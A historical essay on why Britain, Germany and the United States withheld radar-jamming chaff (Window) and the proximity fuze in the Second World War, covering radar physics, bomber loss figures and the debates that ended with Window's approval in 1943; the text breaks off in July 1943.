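# Withholding chaff and the proximity fuze in the Second World War for fear of enemy copying

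## Why a new weapon might be kept unused

During the Second World War, the Allies held back two working devices because they feared the enemy would copy them. One was Window, the British code name for thin metal-coated strips that aircraft dropped to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. Americans called it chaff. Britain had it ready in 1942 but first used it in July 1943, over Hamburg. The other was the proximity fuze, a small radio device that detonates a shell as it passes near a target. The United States and Britain at first confined the fuze largely to places where the enemy could not recover an unexploded shell, and they released it for general use over land only in late 1944.

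Window is the stranger of the two cases because by 1942 the British and German air forces both knew how to blind enemy radar with the strips, and both held back. The German code name was Düppel. According to a wartime timetable summarised in *Düppel considerations*, a conference of professors met on 19 January 1942 to discuss how to counter such strips, eighteen months before Britain dropped any. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, kept the German test results secret and forbade the use of the strips. Hugh Griffiths of University College London, writing in IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2020), finds much the same reasoning on both sides: the enemy would find the strips, understand them and drop his own, and nobody had a good countermeasure.

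Two museums that hold surviving strips give different reasons why both sides withheld chaff. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* cites fear that the enemy would use the strips against one's own radar. The Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil* emphasizes that neither side was sure the other knew the technique. Both explanations can be true, but they imply different things about when withholding stops being worthwhile. If the danger is that use will teach the enemy the technique, it disappears once he has learned it for himself. If he already knows it and is holding back for fear of teaching you, using it first still hurts you, because it removes his reason for restraint.

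### How radar found a bomber at night

A radar set sends out a short pulse of radio waves, some of which bounce off an aircraft and return. The delay gives the aircraft's distance. Radio waves travel 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo from 30 kilometres away returns after one five-thousandth of a second. The direction in which the aerial points gives the bearing. The shorter the wavelength, the better a set can tell one object from another (Royal Air Force Historical Society, 2003). British airborne sets went from a wavelength of 1.5 metres in 1940 to 10 centimetres by 1942.

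Radar is vulnerable because its receiver registers anything that sends back energy at its wavelength, and an operator has to decide which echoes are aircraft. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar 'jamming'*, Robert Watson-Watt, who devised Britain's first radar chain, expected from the start that an enemy could fairly easily drown out the echoes by transmitting on a similar frequency.

Night defence needed radar for three jobs, and no single set of the period could do them all. Early-warning radar had a long range but gave only a rough position. The German set, Freya, reached about 75 miles but could not measure height. Gun-laying radar had a shorter range but was more precise. The German Würzburg, working at a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, reached only about 25 miles but fixed an aircraft's position and height closely enough to aim a gun or a searchlight. Squadron Leader Rob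 O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* gives these figures and describes a larger Würzburg, with a 40-mile range, for directing fighters. Night fighters carried airborne interception radar to find bombers in the dark. It had the shortest range of the three types, and the German set, Lichtenstein, reached about four nautical miles.

Germany linked the radar sets in a belt of defended boxes that ran from Kiel south-west past Luxembourg. Freya gave warning of a raid. Inside each box, one Würzburg followed a single bomber while another followed a single fighter, and a controller on the ground directed the fighter towards its target. When the two aircraft were about a nautical mile apart, the controller handed over to the fighter's crew, who switched on Lichtenstein and closed in, according to Thomas Withington's *Bringing It All Back Home*.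 The arrangement worked well against bombers that arrived singly, but a controller could handle only one interception at a time. British intelligence had spotted this limit by May 1942, according to the Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*.

Bomber Command, the RAF's bombing force, responded by sending its aircraft through in a dense stream. Over Cologne on 30 May 1942 the three successive waves lost 4.8, 4.1 and 1.9 per cent of their aircraft, which suggests that the defenders were running out of capacity. Average losses still rose as Lichtenstein came into service, from 2.5 per cent to 3.7 per cent between February and May 1942, and then to about 5 per cent from June, though O'Dell attributes part of the summer losses to clear nights. RAF studies concluded that losses of 5 per cent sustained over three months would leave a bomber force unacceptably weak. A little under half of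 all crews would survive thirty raids at a loss rate of 2.5 per cent per raid, but only about one in five would at 5 per cent.

Germany's radar-guided air defences depended almost entirely on one wavelength, 53 centimetres. The Würzburg radar aimed the guns and its larger version guided the fighters, so anything that interfered with that wavelength would impair both at once.

Britain had built much the same kind of system, and had learned during the Blitz of 1940 and 1941 how hard it was to intercept bombers at night without it. *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (Douglas, 1948), Sholto Douglas's despatch as head of the RAF's home fighter force, describes a chain of some 80 coastal radar stations that was precise enough for daylight interceptions but not for night ones. The range of his fighters' own radar was no greater than the aircraft's height above the ground, and never much more than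 three miles. A ground controller had to guide the fighter to within that range of its target, and could do so reliably only after a new kind of ground radar arrived early in 1941.

In September and October 1940 the defences claimed 79 night bombers, about half of one per cent of German sorties. On the nights Douglas cites from the second half of 1941, they claimed 6 to 12 per cent of the raiders. The comparison is rough, because these are claims rather than confirmed losses, Douglas chose the nights, and moonlight helped the defences on some of them. But it gives some idea of what Britain stood to lose if German bombers began dropping chaff.

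### Why anti-aircraft shells usually missed

Anti-aircraft guns shot down fewer aircraft than their numbers suggest. Britain had 2,100 heavy guns at the end of 1942, according to their commander, General Frederick Pile, in The London Gazette (1947). A gunner had little chance of hitting a bomber directly at 18,000 feet, so the shell had to burst close by. It was set off by a time fuze, in effect a clock set before firing.

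If a shell took twenty seconds to reach its height, a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour would move more than a mile in that time. A calculating machine called a predictor worked out where the aircraft would be, assuming it held its course, and gave the gun crew a direction to aim and a time to set on the fuze. The prediction could be wrong if the height was mismeasured or the pilot turned. Even with perfect aim, a small fault in the fuze's clock could make the shell burst too far away to do damage, since a shell travelling at 1,000 feet a second moves 100 feet in a tenth of a second.

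According to NavWeaps, setting fuzes by hand also limited the rate of fire on British destroyers, because even a well-trained man needed four or five seconds for each one. The aircraft carrier *Illustrious* fired about 3,000 rounds from its 4.5-inch guns during the attacks of January 1941 and still took eight bomb hits.

At night or through cloud, gunners often fired barrages into a patch of sky the bombers had to pass through instead of aiming at individual aircraft. The 6th Anti-Aircraft Division's *Some Problems and Achievements of Anti-Aircraft Gunnery during the Battle of Britain* (1941) reports that over the first fourteen months of the war, the division's heavy guns fired 298 rounds for each aircraft claimed when they could see the target, and 2,444 when they could not or when they fired barrages. The true figures were probably higher, since the official historian who edited the report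 warns that all sides overclaimed in busy periods, sometimes grossly. Spartacus Educational's *Anti-Aircraft Weapons*, a weaker source, gives 30,000 shells per aircraft at first, 11,000 in October 1940 and 4,000 by January 1941. The counts differ, but all of them put firing blind at thousands of rounds per aircraft.

An automatic fuze-setter of 1943 raised the rate of fire of Pile's standard heavy gun by about half, and later versions more than tripled it. But the bursting time still had to be predicted. A fuze that sensed the target would remove that step, and the gunners would only have to send the shell close enough.

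### What use gives away

Using a device can show the enemy that it works and give them both a specimen to copy and a reason to develop countermeasures, meaning equipment or tactics that reduce its effect. These consequences do not always occur together, and the importance of each depends on the device.

Knowing that a weapon works saves an enemy from assigning scarce engineers to an idea that fails. For chaff, this knowledge is nearly the whole secret, because anyone who has it and can measure a foil strip can make more. It is a much smaller part of the secret of the proximity fuze, because a radio set that survives being fired from a gun is hard to make. An enemy can also discover independently that a weapon works, as the German professors had, and British secrecy could not undo that.

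A captured example of a weapon helps the enemy most when the weapon is hard to make. In February 1942 British raiders carried off a nearly complete Würzburg from Bruneval on the French coast. The Germans recovered a set of Gee, a British radio navigation aid, from a shot-down bomber and were startled by its performance when they tested it. The RAF was already guarding against such losses in December 1940, when Douglas sent a squadron of night fighters to patrol over German airfields in France and the Low Countries. He had their airborne radar removed first because its "capture could not be risked". Over the next year these patrols, flown mostly by that squadron, claimed 21 enemy aircraft for the loss of ten of their own. Some of those ten might otherwise have allowed Germany, which had no airborne radar in service until February 1942, to capture a British set. The RAF gave up some of the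 radar's value to keep it from the enemy, but went on using it over England, where a crash would not expose it to capture.

An enemy can counter a device without copying it, and sometimes without capturing one. Bomber Command began using Gee in strength on the night of 8 March 1942. The Germans formed a unit to jam it in July, and by August Gee was badly impaired over occupied Europe. The British developed their countermeasure to the Lichtenstein radar from its radio signals alone. In December 1942 a Wellington bomber flew over Germany as bait, and its crew recorded the signals of a fighter as it shot at them and sent the information home. By late April 1943 a jammer on the Suffolk coast could cut the radar's range from four nautical miles to 1,500 feet, according to Withington.

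Exclusive use is the period in which one side uses a device and the other can neither copy nor counter it. The copying lag is the time between a device's first use and the enemy's use of its own version. Exclusive use may be much shorter than the copying lag, because a countermeasure can end it before the enemy has a copy. For Gee, it lasted about five months and was ended by jamming rather than copying. Outside the jammed area, Gee still worked well enough to hold a bomber stream together.

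### Use it now, or wait

The owner of a new device can use it now and benefit until the enemy copies it, or wait until exposure would do less harm. In an invented example, the device saves its owner 20 aircraft a month, the enemy takes six months to copy it, and the owner then loses 30 aircraft a month to the enemy's version. If he uses the device at once, he is 120 aircraft ahead when the copy appears, and from then on his lead shrinks by ten a month. Using it at once is therefore better than withholding it only if the war ends within a year of the copy's appearance.

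Waiting makes sense when one of those numbers is about to change. The enemy may be losing the bombers it would need to exploit a copy, the owner may be close to having a radar that the device cannot fool, or the war may be nearly over. But each month of delay loses 20 aircraft that the device would have saved, and the enemy may use its own version first.

The figures for 1942 do not clearly support Britain's decision to wait. German fighters shot down 305 of Bomber Command's aircraft between July and December, 2.3 per cent of all sorties, and Window might have saved many of them. Most of Germany's bomber strength was in Russia, leaving only a remnant in the west. *The Dwindling Threat*, a chapter of the British official history on ibiblio, compares the raid on Cologne at the end of May, by more than a thousand British aircraft, with the Luftwaffe's reply against Canterbury the next night,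 by some eighty or ninety crews. If both sides had started dropping foil that summer, Britain should have gained more because it was doing most of the bombing, which makes Göring's ban easier to understand than the British one.

The British could not know whether the German bombers would stay away. Nearly 500 of them had attacked Coventry in a single night in November 1940. In the spring of 1942 Hitler brought two bomber groups back from Sicily to raid lightly defended English cities. Pile records in his despatch in The London Gazette that he had to start work within 72 hours on defending 28 towns that had no defences. A German victory in Russia would have freed far more aircraft than those two groups, and they would have faced a night defence that depended on radar.

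## 1937 to 1942: Britain invents Window and decides not to use it

In 1937 Gerald Touch, who was working on radar with Watson-Watt, suggested that lengths of wire hung from balloons or parachutes might swamp a radar set with false echoes. The physicist R. V. Jones made a similar suggestion about pieces of metal foil falling through the air. No one in Britain seriously tried the idea for four years. Disrupting radar mostly helps the side doing the bombing, which was Germany until the middle of 1941.

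The British also knew too little about the German radar they would be jamming. Foil works best when its length suits the radar's wavelength, and the British had no good photograph of a German set until February 1941. By then Jones was in charge of scientific intelligence for the Air Staff. In a 1947 lecture, reprinted as the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, he describes how his section found the Würzburg at Bruneval. It appeared as a speck beside a larger radar, and they had to compare several photographs to be sure it was not dust. According to Price's *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* (1985), the raiders who later seized it also brought back one of its operators.

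### Joan Curran's trials

The Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), which developed radar for the RAF and was then on the Dorset coast, took up the idea in late 1941. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, the first aim was to deceive anti-aircraft guns on the enemy coast that might be controlled by radar. Robert Cockburn, who ran the work on countermeasures, gave the trials to Joan Curran, a physicist from the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge and the only woman among TRE's scientists.

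In a recollection printed by IEEE AESS, Curran describes cutting up copper foil and joining the pieces into strings or ladders. She tried them one Saturday morning at Sturminster Marshall, a ground station that directed British night fighters. The station's display showed echoes as deflections of a base line, and the foil deflected the whole line at once. Later she used condenser paper, and the strips became thinner and thinner. Most of the effort then went into packing and dropping them, because throwing them over the side of an aircraft did not work well enough. After TRE moved inland to Malvern, larger trials took place over the North Sea, and she watched a final big one at Drem in Scotland with Cockburn.

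The code name had to be unrelated to the technique, so Albert Rowe, TRE's superintendent, looked around the room where he and Cockburn were sitting and proposed "Window".

The radar that Curran blinded on that first Saturday was British, and of the type that night interception over England depended on. The people running the trials therefore had evidence from the start that the strips would also blind British radar.

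### Why the strips were about 27 centimetres long

When a radio wave meets a strip of metal, it drives an electric current back and forth, and the current sends out another wave. If the strip is about half a wavelength long, each swing of the current arrives back in step with the next push from the incoming wave, so the current builds up and the strip behaves like a small transmitting aerial tuned to the radar. The Würzburg worked at 560 megahertz, a wavelength of about 53.6 centimetres, so strips used against it had to be about 27 centimetres long. A strip resonates at slightly less than half a wavelength, which probably explains why some accounts give 25 centimetres or ten inches.

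Engineers measure the strength of an echo as an area, the radar cross-section. It is the area that would have to catch the radar's beam, and scatter what it caught equally in all directions, to return an echo of that strength. For a resonant strip lying square to the beam and parallel to the wave's electric field, aerial theory gives

cross-section = G² × wavelength² ÷ π

where G, about 1.64, is how much more strongly a half-wave aerial radiates broadside than one that radiates equally in every direction. That comes to 0.86 times the wavelength squared. Falling strips point every way, and one that is end-on to the radar returns almost nothing. Averaging over all directions reduces the figure to a little under a fifth of the maximum, or about 0.15 times the wavelength squared.

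At a wavelength of 53.6 centimetres, the average echoing area of a strip is 0.15 × 0.536², or about 0.043 square metres. That is eight times the surface of a strip 27 centimetres by 2, which is 0.0054 square metres. The echoes of randomly scattered strips add together, so 2,000 strips have an echoing area of about 86 square metres. A four-engined bomber's echo varied enormously with its angle to the radar, but some tens of square metres is a reasonable average. A bundle of 2,000 strips could therefore pass for one heavy bomber or more.

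The calculation assumes that the strips separate. Strips that stick together act as one piece of metal, and early American tests failed because the foil fell in clumps, so Curran was right to take care over packing.

A strip also loses the aircraft's forward speed almost as soon as it is dropped. The cloud of strips drifts and slowly sinks while the bomber flies out of it. One bundle therefore gives a radar operator a false target but does not hide the bomber for long, and a single aircraft dropping a series of bundles would lay a trail leading towards itself. A dense stream of bombers all dropping bundles could fill the whole area with echoes.

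The table gives the half-wave length for each of the main radars. The German wavelengths follow from the frequencies in Price.

| Radar | Use | Wavelength | Half-wave strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freya | German early warning | 2.4 m | 1.2 m |
| Seetakt | German coastal search and naval gunnery | 81 cm | 41 cm |
| Lichtenstein | German night fighters | 61 cm | 31 cm |
| Würzburg | German guns, searchlights and fighter control | 54 cm | 27 cm |
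| British airborne radar, 1940 | Night fighters | 1.5 m | 75 cm |
| British airborne radar, 1942 | Night fighters | 10 cm | 5 cm |

Strips cut for the Würzburg would have little effect on Freya, so the Germans would still see a raid coming but would lose the ability to aim at it. The same strips could also interfere with Lichtenstein, whose wavelength was close to the Würzburg's. According to Price, foil proved devastating in early tests in Britain, Germany and the United States against precision radars working between about 200 and 600 megahertz. The older British airborne sets were at the bottom of that range, at 200 megahertz (1.5 metres).

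### Permission given and withdrawn

The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the three services, seem to have approved Window for Bomber Command in April 1942, but the approval seems to have lapsed in May. Purbeck Radar, a local history group, says the RAF used Window that April. Every other account dates its first use to July 1943, so Purbeck Radar may have mistaken the approval for use.

Accounts differ over who stopped Window from being used. The History Man at Large (2011), a popular blog and a weak authority, says Sholto Douglas at Fighter Command played the leading part. In its account, Douglas objected that the Germans would soon pick up the strips, work out their purpose and fit their own bombers with them. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, wanted Window to protect his crews. The argument reached the War Cabinet, which decided that the risks outweighed the benefits, but Harris kept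 asking to use it.

Other accounts give more weight to Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell (formerly Frederick Lindemann). Cherwell warned that if the RAF used the strips, the Luftwaffe would quickly copy them and could begin a new Blitz. Fighter Command and Anti-Aircraft Command, which would have had to meet that attack, agreed. Both versions could be true if Douglas made the complaint and Cherwell used his influence to support it. Cherwell plainly had a say in the programme, since according to Price he allowed British tests of Window to continue on condition of the strictest security.

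Those tests were partly meant to find out how well British radar would work against foil. Later in 1942, Derek Jackson, a physicist who flew as a night-fighter radar operator, tried the strips against Fighter Command's airborne sets. They seem to have disrupted the new 10-centimetre radar as well as the older sets. This weakened the obvious argument for waiting, which was that the new sets would soon make Britain safe.

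The physics suggests why a shorter radar wavelength was only a partial defence against Window. At 10 centimetres, a half-wave strip has a cross-section of only 0.0015 square metres, so matching the 86 square metres of the earlier example takes about 57,000 strips instead of 2,000. But each strip is less than a fifth as long, so at the same width and thickness the total weight of foil rises only about fivefold, which a bomber could carry. A 10-centimetre set is also harder to jam because it can form a narrower beam, which takes in less of the cloud at a time.

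American tests from the same period also suggested that radar was vulnerable to jamming, although they used radio transmitters instead of foil. A group at Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory, which developed American radar countermeasures, tried jamming an American searchlight radar and a British airborne set for finding ships. One of the engineers told Price that both were "painfully easy" to jam, but the group expected the newer short-wave sets to be considerably harder.

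### The case for keeping Window secret

Cherwell supported bombing, and in March 1942 he had urged Churchill to concentrate on destroying the houses of German workers. He objected to Window because he thought Germany could easily copy it and Britain would fare badly if it did.

The Germans could easily copy Window, since any raid would scatter thousands of samples over their territory. To jam British radar they would need strips of a different length, about 75 centimetres for the older sets, but they could find the wavelength by listening to the transmissions. Most other electronic equipment was far harder to copy. American manufacturers had great difficulty making a self-tuning radio receiver designed by the Harvard laboratory. James McRae, the officer who handled procurement for the Army Signal Corps, suggested dropping one on Japan so that the Japanese would waste the rest of the war trying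 to build it.

The British used other forms of radar deception while the ban on Window was in force. In August 1942 the RAF began using Moonshine, an airborne device that sent back a larger pulse for each one it received from a Freya radar, so that a single aircraft looked like a formation. On 6 August eight Defiant fighters carrying it flew over the Channel near Portland, and an estimated 26 German fighters took off to meet the apparent raid. Six days later the same aircraft flew the same course with the device switched off, and no German fighters appeared. On 17 August nine Moonshine aircraft, three American bombers and 97 Spitfires made a feint towards Dunkirk while twelve other bombers attacked Rouen. According to the British report, an estimated 150 German fighters took off to meet the feint.

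The Germans might also have discovered Moonshine by noticing that no bombers followed. But the equipment stayed inside aircraft that turned back about ten miles from the enemy coast, and unlike Window, it could not be copied with ordinary foil. Britain was willing to deceive German radar when doing so did not show Germany how to deceive British radar.

It is harder to judge how badly Britain would have fared. Curran had shown that foil could blind the ground controllers the night fighters depended on. It would also have pushed the anti-aircraft guns back towards firing blind on every dark or cloudy night. German bombers were attacking English cities again in the spring of 1942, so the danger behind the two commands' objections was at least partly real.

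The weakness in Cherwell's argument was that Window would help Germany only if it had bombers to spare and Britain had defences worth jamming. In the winter of 1940, the British defences had brought down so few night bombers that jamming them could hardly have helped the Luftwaffe much. By 1942 the defences were good enough to be worth jamming, but most of the German bombers were no longer available. Their departure for Russia was the main reason the Blitz had ended. If they came back in strength, Window would reduce their losses, but the decision to bring them back would depend on the eastern front.

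### The case for using it

Bomber Command lost 4.1 per cent of its aircraft per raid in 1942, according to the RAF history on ibiblio, which calls the rate altogether too high for an offensive that was meant to grow. The rate did not improve in the first quarter of 1943. At 4.1 per cent, about 28 crews in a hundred would survive thirty raids.

In the second half of 1942, losses to German fighters came to 2.3 per cent of sorties. If Window had prevented half of these losses (the proportion is a guess), the overall loss rate would have fallen to about 3 per cent, and 41 crews in a hundred would have survived. Over those six months, Window would have saved about 150 bombers carrying some 900 men, not counting any aircraft saved from anti-aircraft guns.

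Ministers had to weigh that against the memory of the Blitz, which had killed more than 40,000 people in Britain. On these figures, if dropping foil raised the chance of a second Blitz on that scale by more than about two percentage points, not using it saved lives on average. This crude estimate leaves out the men lost if the delay ran past the six months, and whatever the extra bombing would have achieved. But it shows how a small risk could outweigh a large and certain loss, and why Cherwell could oppose using foil without thinking a new Blitz was likely.

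Jones disputed this account of the risk. In his 1947 lecture he says that he and his colleagues had fought for Window for at least six months before the Air Ministry's last appeal to Churchill in 1943. That dates his campaign to about the start of 1943, well after the reversal of spring 1942. By then he had a better argument than anyone had in April 1942, because in December his section had learned that the Germans already knew of the technique and were afraid to use it. He concluded that fear of teaching them was no longer a reason to wait. This was a good answer to Douglas's objection about the Germans finding the strips, but a weaker one to Cherwell, since using Window would still remove the Germans' own reason for restraint.

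Jones also had an obligation to the people who had found the German radars for him. One Belgian agent, asked to locate some searchlights, broke into the hut of the officer who commanded the searchlights across about half of Belgium and took the map that showed all of them, along with the radar stations. Jones thought nothing demoralised such people more than seeing no action follow from their work. A government that withholds a countermeasure to protect a secret may therefore lose some of the intelligence that made the countermeasure possible. It is impossible to say how large that loss was in 1942, and Jones gives no example of a source who gave up.

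Jones recalls "a little difficulty" in persuading Bomber Command that anti-aircraft fire was not its main cause of loss, which does not fit easily with the picture of Harris pleading for Window. The timing may explain some of the discrepancy, or Harris may have been keener than his staff. The dispute should have mattered less than Jones implies, because the Würzburg radar aimed the guns as well as guiding the fighters. A commander who blamed the guns for his losses had almost as much reason to want Window as one who blamed the fighters.

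The Americans had a similar muddle at the end of 1942 over Carpet, a radio jammer that worked against the Würzburg. Their bombers in Europe attacked only in clear weather, when German gunners could aim by eye, so there was no official requirement for Carpet and it could not go into production. McRae ordered a hundred on his own responsibility, at perhaps $5,000 each.

### The Americans stop dropping foil, and improve it

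Frederick Terman, the director of the Harvard laboratory, heard about Window on a visit to England in the spring of 1942. According to Price, the British were then experimenting with large oblongs of foil whose size was unrelated to the radar's wavelength. These sound like the sheets from an early British scheme, which were the size of a notebook page and printed to double as propaganda leaflets.

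Back in the United States, Terman passed the idea to his colleague Win Salisbury, who cut foil to resonant lengths and rolled it by hand into tubes about as thick as a cigarette. A thick conductor responds to a wider range of frequencies than a thin one, so one size of tube could work against several radars. In July 1942 Salisbury dropped the tubes from an old B-18 bomber near Boston, against one of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's radars.

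The US Navy then ordered an end to the tests and posted armed marines around the B-18 to enforce the order. American work on foil stopped for some months.

The Navy's order was stricter than Cherwell's rule, which let his tests go on and so gave Britain at least a chance to learn how to cope with Window. All three countries were holding back foil until they had a countermeasure, but that was hard to develop without dropping foil in front of a radar, and radar crews could not practise against something they were not allowed to know about. At about the beginning of 1943, Stanley Kaisel and other Harvard engineers turned a 100-watt jammer on Boston's radar defences during an exercise, apparently without asking. The searchlights lost the aircraft, wandered and went out. Kaisel also found that a well-trained operator could do a good deal to see through jamming, yet the radar staff of the Atlantic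 Fleet's cruisers and destroyers knew nothing about it.

With flights forbidden, Terman turned to theory and asked L. J. Chu, an expert on aerials, to calculate how strongly pieces of foil would reflect at different frequencies. Over a few months, Chu worked out the cross-section of randomly oriented rectangles for various ratios of width to height, then derived formulas for cylinders, elongated ellipsoids and other shapes. Terman believed this was the first theoretical study of the subject, because the British work he had seen was all experimental. He could do nothing else with the report, so he put it in a safe.

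Some months later Terman decided that somebody was bound to use foil before long, and that the United States should be ready. He gave the report to Fred Whipple, an astronomer who had recently joined the laboratory, and asked him to look for practical uses. Whipple noticed that, according to Chu's formulas, a pound of foil gives its greatest echo over a wide band of frequencies when it is cut into resonant strips, and that narrower strips give a greater echo. Chu had not drawn this conclusion. Surprisingly, the advantage of narrow strips held even far from resonance.

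At resonance, the echo of a half-wave strip depends much more on its length than on its width. Cutting a strip 2 centimetres wide lengthwise into six therefore gives six strips that each reflect nearly as well as the original, for the same total weight of metal. A bomber could produce nearly six times the echo with the same load, provided the narrower strips did not tangle or stick.

Terman's laboratory sent the finding to TRE, which tested thin strips at once and confirmed it. British accounts do not credit Whipple with it. Curran remembered the strips growing thinner in the course of her own work, and Bournemouth University gives their size as ten inches by an eighth of an inch (about 3 millimetres) in the same passage that dates the invention to late 1941. Purbeck Radar, however, says the chosen strips were 1 or 2 centimetres wide. Most likely, Curran had already been narrowing the strips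 by experiment, and Whipple's result showed how far it was worth narrowing them. The eighth-of-an-inch size may date from later than 1941. Price's version relies on Terman's memory, so it could easily overstate the American share.

If Price has the order of events right, the Window that Bomber Command would have carried in the spring of 1942 needed several times the weight of foil that the later version did for the same effect. If so, Window improved during the delay, though nobody had ordered the delay for that purpose, and earlier use might have sped up the same work. After the British tests, the RAF ordered large quantities of strips cut to half the Würzburg's wavelength, which went into storage as they were made.

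## Late 1942 to July 1943: the decision is reversed and Window is used at Hamburg

While the strips went into storage, the secret was getting out in Britain. The RAF had come so close to using Window in the spring of 1942 that airmen gossiped about it, and soon afterwards the *Daily Mirror* dismayed the Air Staff by printing a cartoon inspired by it. Officials tried to repair the damage by spreading a rumour that the trials had failed completely.

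On 24 October 1942 Jones's section reported that it was "certain" the Germans fully understood the principle of Window. Jones later dated this discovery to December, which may be when he learned that they were also afraid to use it. A week after the report, Henry Tizard, who had chaired the committee that backed Britain's first radar, argued that there was no longer any reason to wait.

Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, called a meeting for 4 November. Douglas attended and was still worried about his night fighters. Tizard and Harris were absent, but Harris sent his senior staff officer, Robert Saundby. Saundby did not press for Window. He suggested that Bomber Command was already upsetting the German defences by putting three hundred or more aircraft an hour over the target. With nobody arguing strongly for Window, the meeting postponed it again.

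Bomber Command had the most to gain from Window but did not ask for it at the meeting, which is another reason to doubt the usual picture of Harris pleading for it. Harris wrote after the war that in 1942 he was "certain that the time had come to take such risks". Jack Furner, in *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare* (2003), calls him unwavering, but adds that Bomber Command's senior air staff officer opposed Window for a time. Furner was a navigator on Stirling bombers in 1943 and knew nothing of the argument at the time. Harris may have thought that, having missed the summer of 1942, he would do better to save Window for the spring.

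### Rising losses and a shrinking threat

In March 1943 Bomber Command began a campaign against the industrial towns of the Ruhr. In 43 major raids, a few of them on targets elsewhere, it lost 872 of the 18,506 aircraft it sent, or 4.7 per cent, and another 2,126 came home damaged. According to O'Dell, the German night-fighter force grew from 132 serviceable aircraft in December 1941 to 371 in June 1943.

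German radar did not cause all of these losses. Some were due to inexperience, which Window could not make up for. In Bomber Command's Canadian group, the loss rate for Wellington bombers rose from 4.4 per cent in April to 9 per cent in June. The Government of Canada's official history attributes much of this rise to the transfer of experienced crews to North Africa and their replacement by new ones.

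An Air Staff memorandum of 28 March estimated that Window would save 35 per cent of the bombers the Germans were shooting down, equal to 1.7 per cent of all sorties. By its figures, fighters caused 70 per cent of the losses to enemy action, and radar guided about half of those fighters. Guns caused the other 30 per cent, and radar aimed about two-thirds of them.

Thirty-five is half of 70, so the estimate seems to be based on Window stopping every radar-guided fighter. It also seems to leave out the guns, which would have added another 20 percentage points. The assumption about fighters was much too optimistic, but leaving out the guns lowered the estimate. B. G. Dickins of Bomber Command's operational research section similarly estimated that Window might save one in three of the aircraft lost to enemy action.

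The other way to reduce losses was to shoot down the night fighters, but this had little success. In June, Fighter Command began sending out Beaufighters with Serrate, a receiver that homed on the Lichtenstein radar. By early September they had made about 1,180 contacts but only twenty combats had followed. The German fighters were often faster and more manoeuvrable.

Meanwhile the German bomber force in the west, already weak in 1942, had become weaker. In the spring of 1943 the Air Ministry estimated that Germany could send 150 to 200 long-range bombers against England in a single maximum effort, but could keep up only 20 to 25 a night. In June it cut these estimates to 75 to 100 for a maximum effort and 10 to 15 a night. Bomber Command was by then sending more than 700 aircraft on its largest raids.

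The growing losses and Germany's weakness in bombers influenced Portal and his staff most. Only the losses were really new, since the Air Staff could have made much the same comparison of bomber forces a year earlier. The comparison had little influence on the discussions until March 1943.

### How far centimetre-wave radar protected Britain

Fighter Command objected that German foil would blind its night fighters. Its newest airborne radar worked at 10 centimetres, which gave some protection against strips cut for older sets. A strip's echo shrinks roughly with the square of the wavelength, so one cut for the old 1.5-metre sets would return perhaps a hundredth as much to a 10-centimetre set. But Jackson's trials had already suggested that foil could interfere with the new sets, and any protection would last only until the Germans cut shorter strips.

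The Germans would first have to know the wavelength, and by early 1943 Bomber Command had risked revealing it for other reasons. H2S, a navigation radar that showed bomber crews a rough map of the ground, also worked at 10 centimetres and was developed from airborne interception radar technology. The RAF first used it over Germany on 30 January 1943. The Germans soon recovered a set from a Stirling that came down near Rotterdam, and it shocked their engineers, whose own research on such radars had barely begun.

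Jones had foreseen this loss. According to *People, ideas, machines VII*, Dominic Cummings's notes on Jones's memoir *The Wizard War*, Jones argued that the new radar should go first to aircraft hunting submarines, because the Germans would soon find a set in a crashed bomber and develop a countermeasure. He lost the argument, and the RAF used the radar in both bombers and submarine-hunting aircraft. At sea it worked for about six months from March 1943 before the Germans understood what was happening.

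The RAF was therefore risking one of its most advanced radars over Germany while still refusing to drop foil there. Even a captured radar was much harder to copy than foil, which made the two policies less inconsistent than they sound.

According to Furner, Fighter Command remained unhappy until it had evidence that a revised airborne radar could tell aircraft from foil. O'Dell also places British modifications to limit the effect of Window before Churchill's approval. Neither gives a date, but the evidence must have come after November 1942, when Douglas was still objecting. It probably did more to remove opposition than to persuade Portal. He argued in July 1943 that Germany had too few bombers to make good use of foil, and this argument would have held even if British radar had remained vulnerable.

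### From Portal's conference to Churchill's approval

Portal called another conference for 2 April 1943, and this time Harris came in person. He warned that without Window his losses would rise further. Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who had replaced Douglas at Fighter Command, sent a deputy.

The conference then learned that Bomber Command could not have used Window properly even with permission. There was too little of it, and it was the wrong size. An automatic launcher was eighteen months away, so a member of each crew would have to drop the bundles by hand, which would be almost a full-time job. The RAF had had plenty of time to prepare during the year Window was kept secret, but apparently nobody had treated the work as urgent.

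The complaint about size may have concerned the night fighters' radar. Strips for the Würzburg needed to be about 27 centimetres long, but Furner gives the length as 30, which is closer to the right size for Lichtenstein. In May 1943 a German crew defected to Scotland in a Junkers 88 with a Lichtenstein set, which the British examined, confirming that foil would work against it. If Furner's figure is right, the RAF may have chosen a length that worked better against the fighters' radar without losing much effect on the guns.

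The conference recommended using Window from 1 May. It arranged for more strips of the correct size, and Portal let Harris arrange for launchers himself. By 14 May, however, the Chiefs of Staff had postponed Window until after the invasion of Sicily. For security, they did not record this decision in the usual way. They presumably feared that German bombers would drop foil in reply and blind the radars protecting the invasion fleet. This argument was more limited than the one of 1942 because it applied to a single operation, and only until the troops were safely ashore.

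By now Cherwell was giving way. On 17 June he told Churchill that "on the whole" the time was "rapidly approaching" when Britain should allow the use of Window. He expected it to save fewer bombers than some of its supporters did, and he still did not want anything to endanger the plans in the Mediterranean.

Cummings dates a meeting about Window with Churchill to 23 June, the date of the Air Ministry minute that cut the estimates of German bomber strength. Jones recalls in his memoir that Watson-Watt opposed Window, and he thought the radar pioneers disliked seeing any radar defeated, even a German one. Leigh-Mallory, whose fighters would have to meet any German reply, accepted the risk because Window would save bomber crews. This reversed Douglas's position, and once Fighter Command's own commander had accepted the risk, it was difficult for anyone else to object on its behalf.

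In mid-July Portal estimated that Window might have saved 230 of the 682 long-range bombers that Bomber Command had lost since the beginning of April, and 16 of the 26 that the Germans had lost in the same period.

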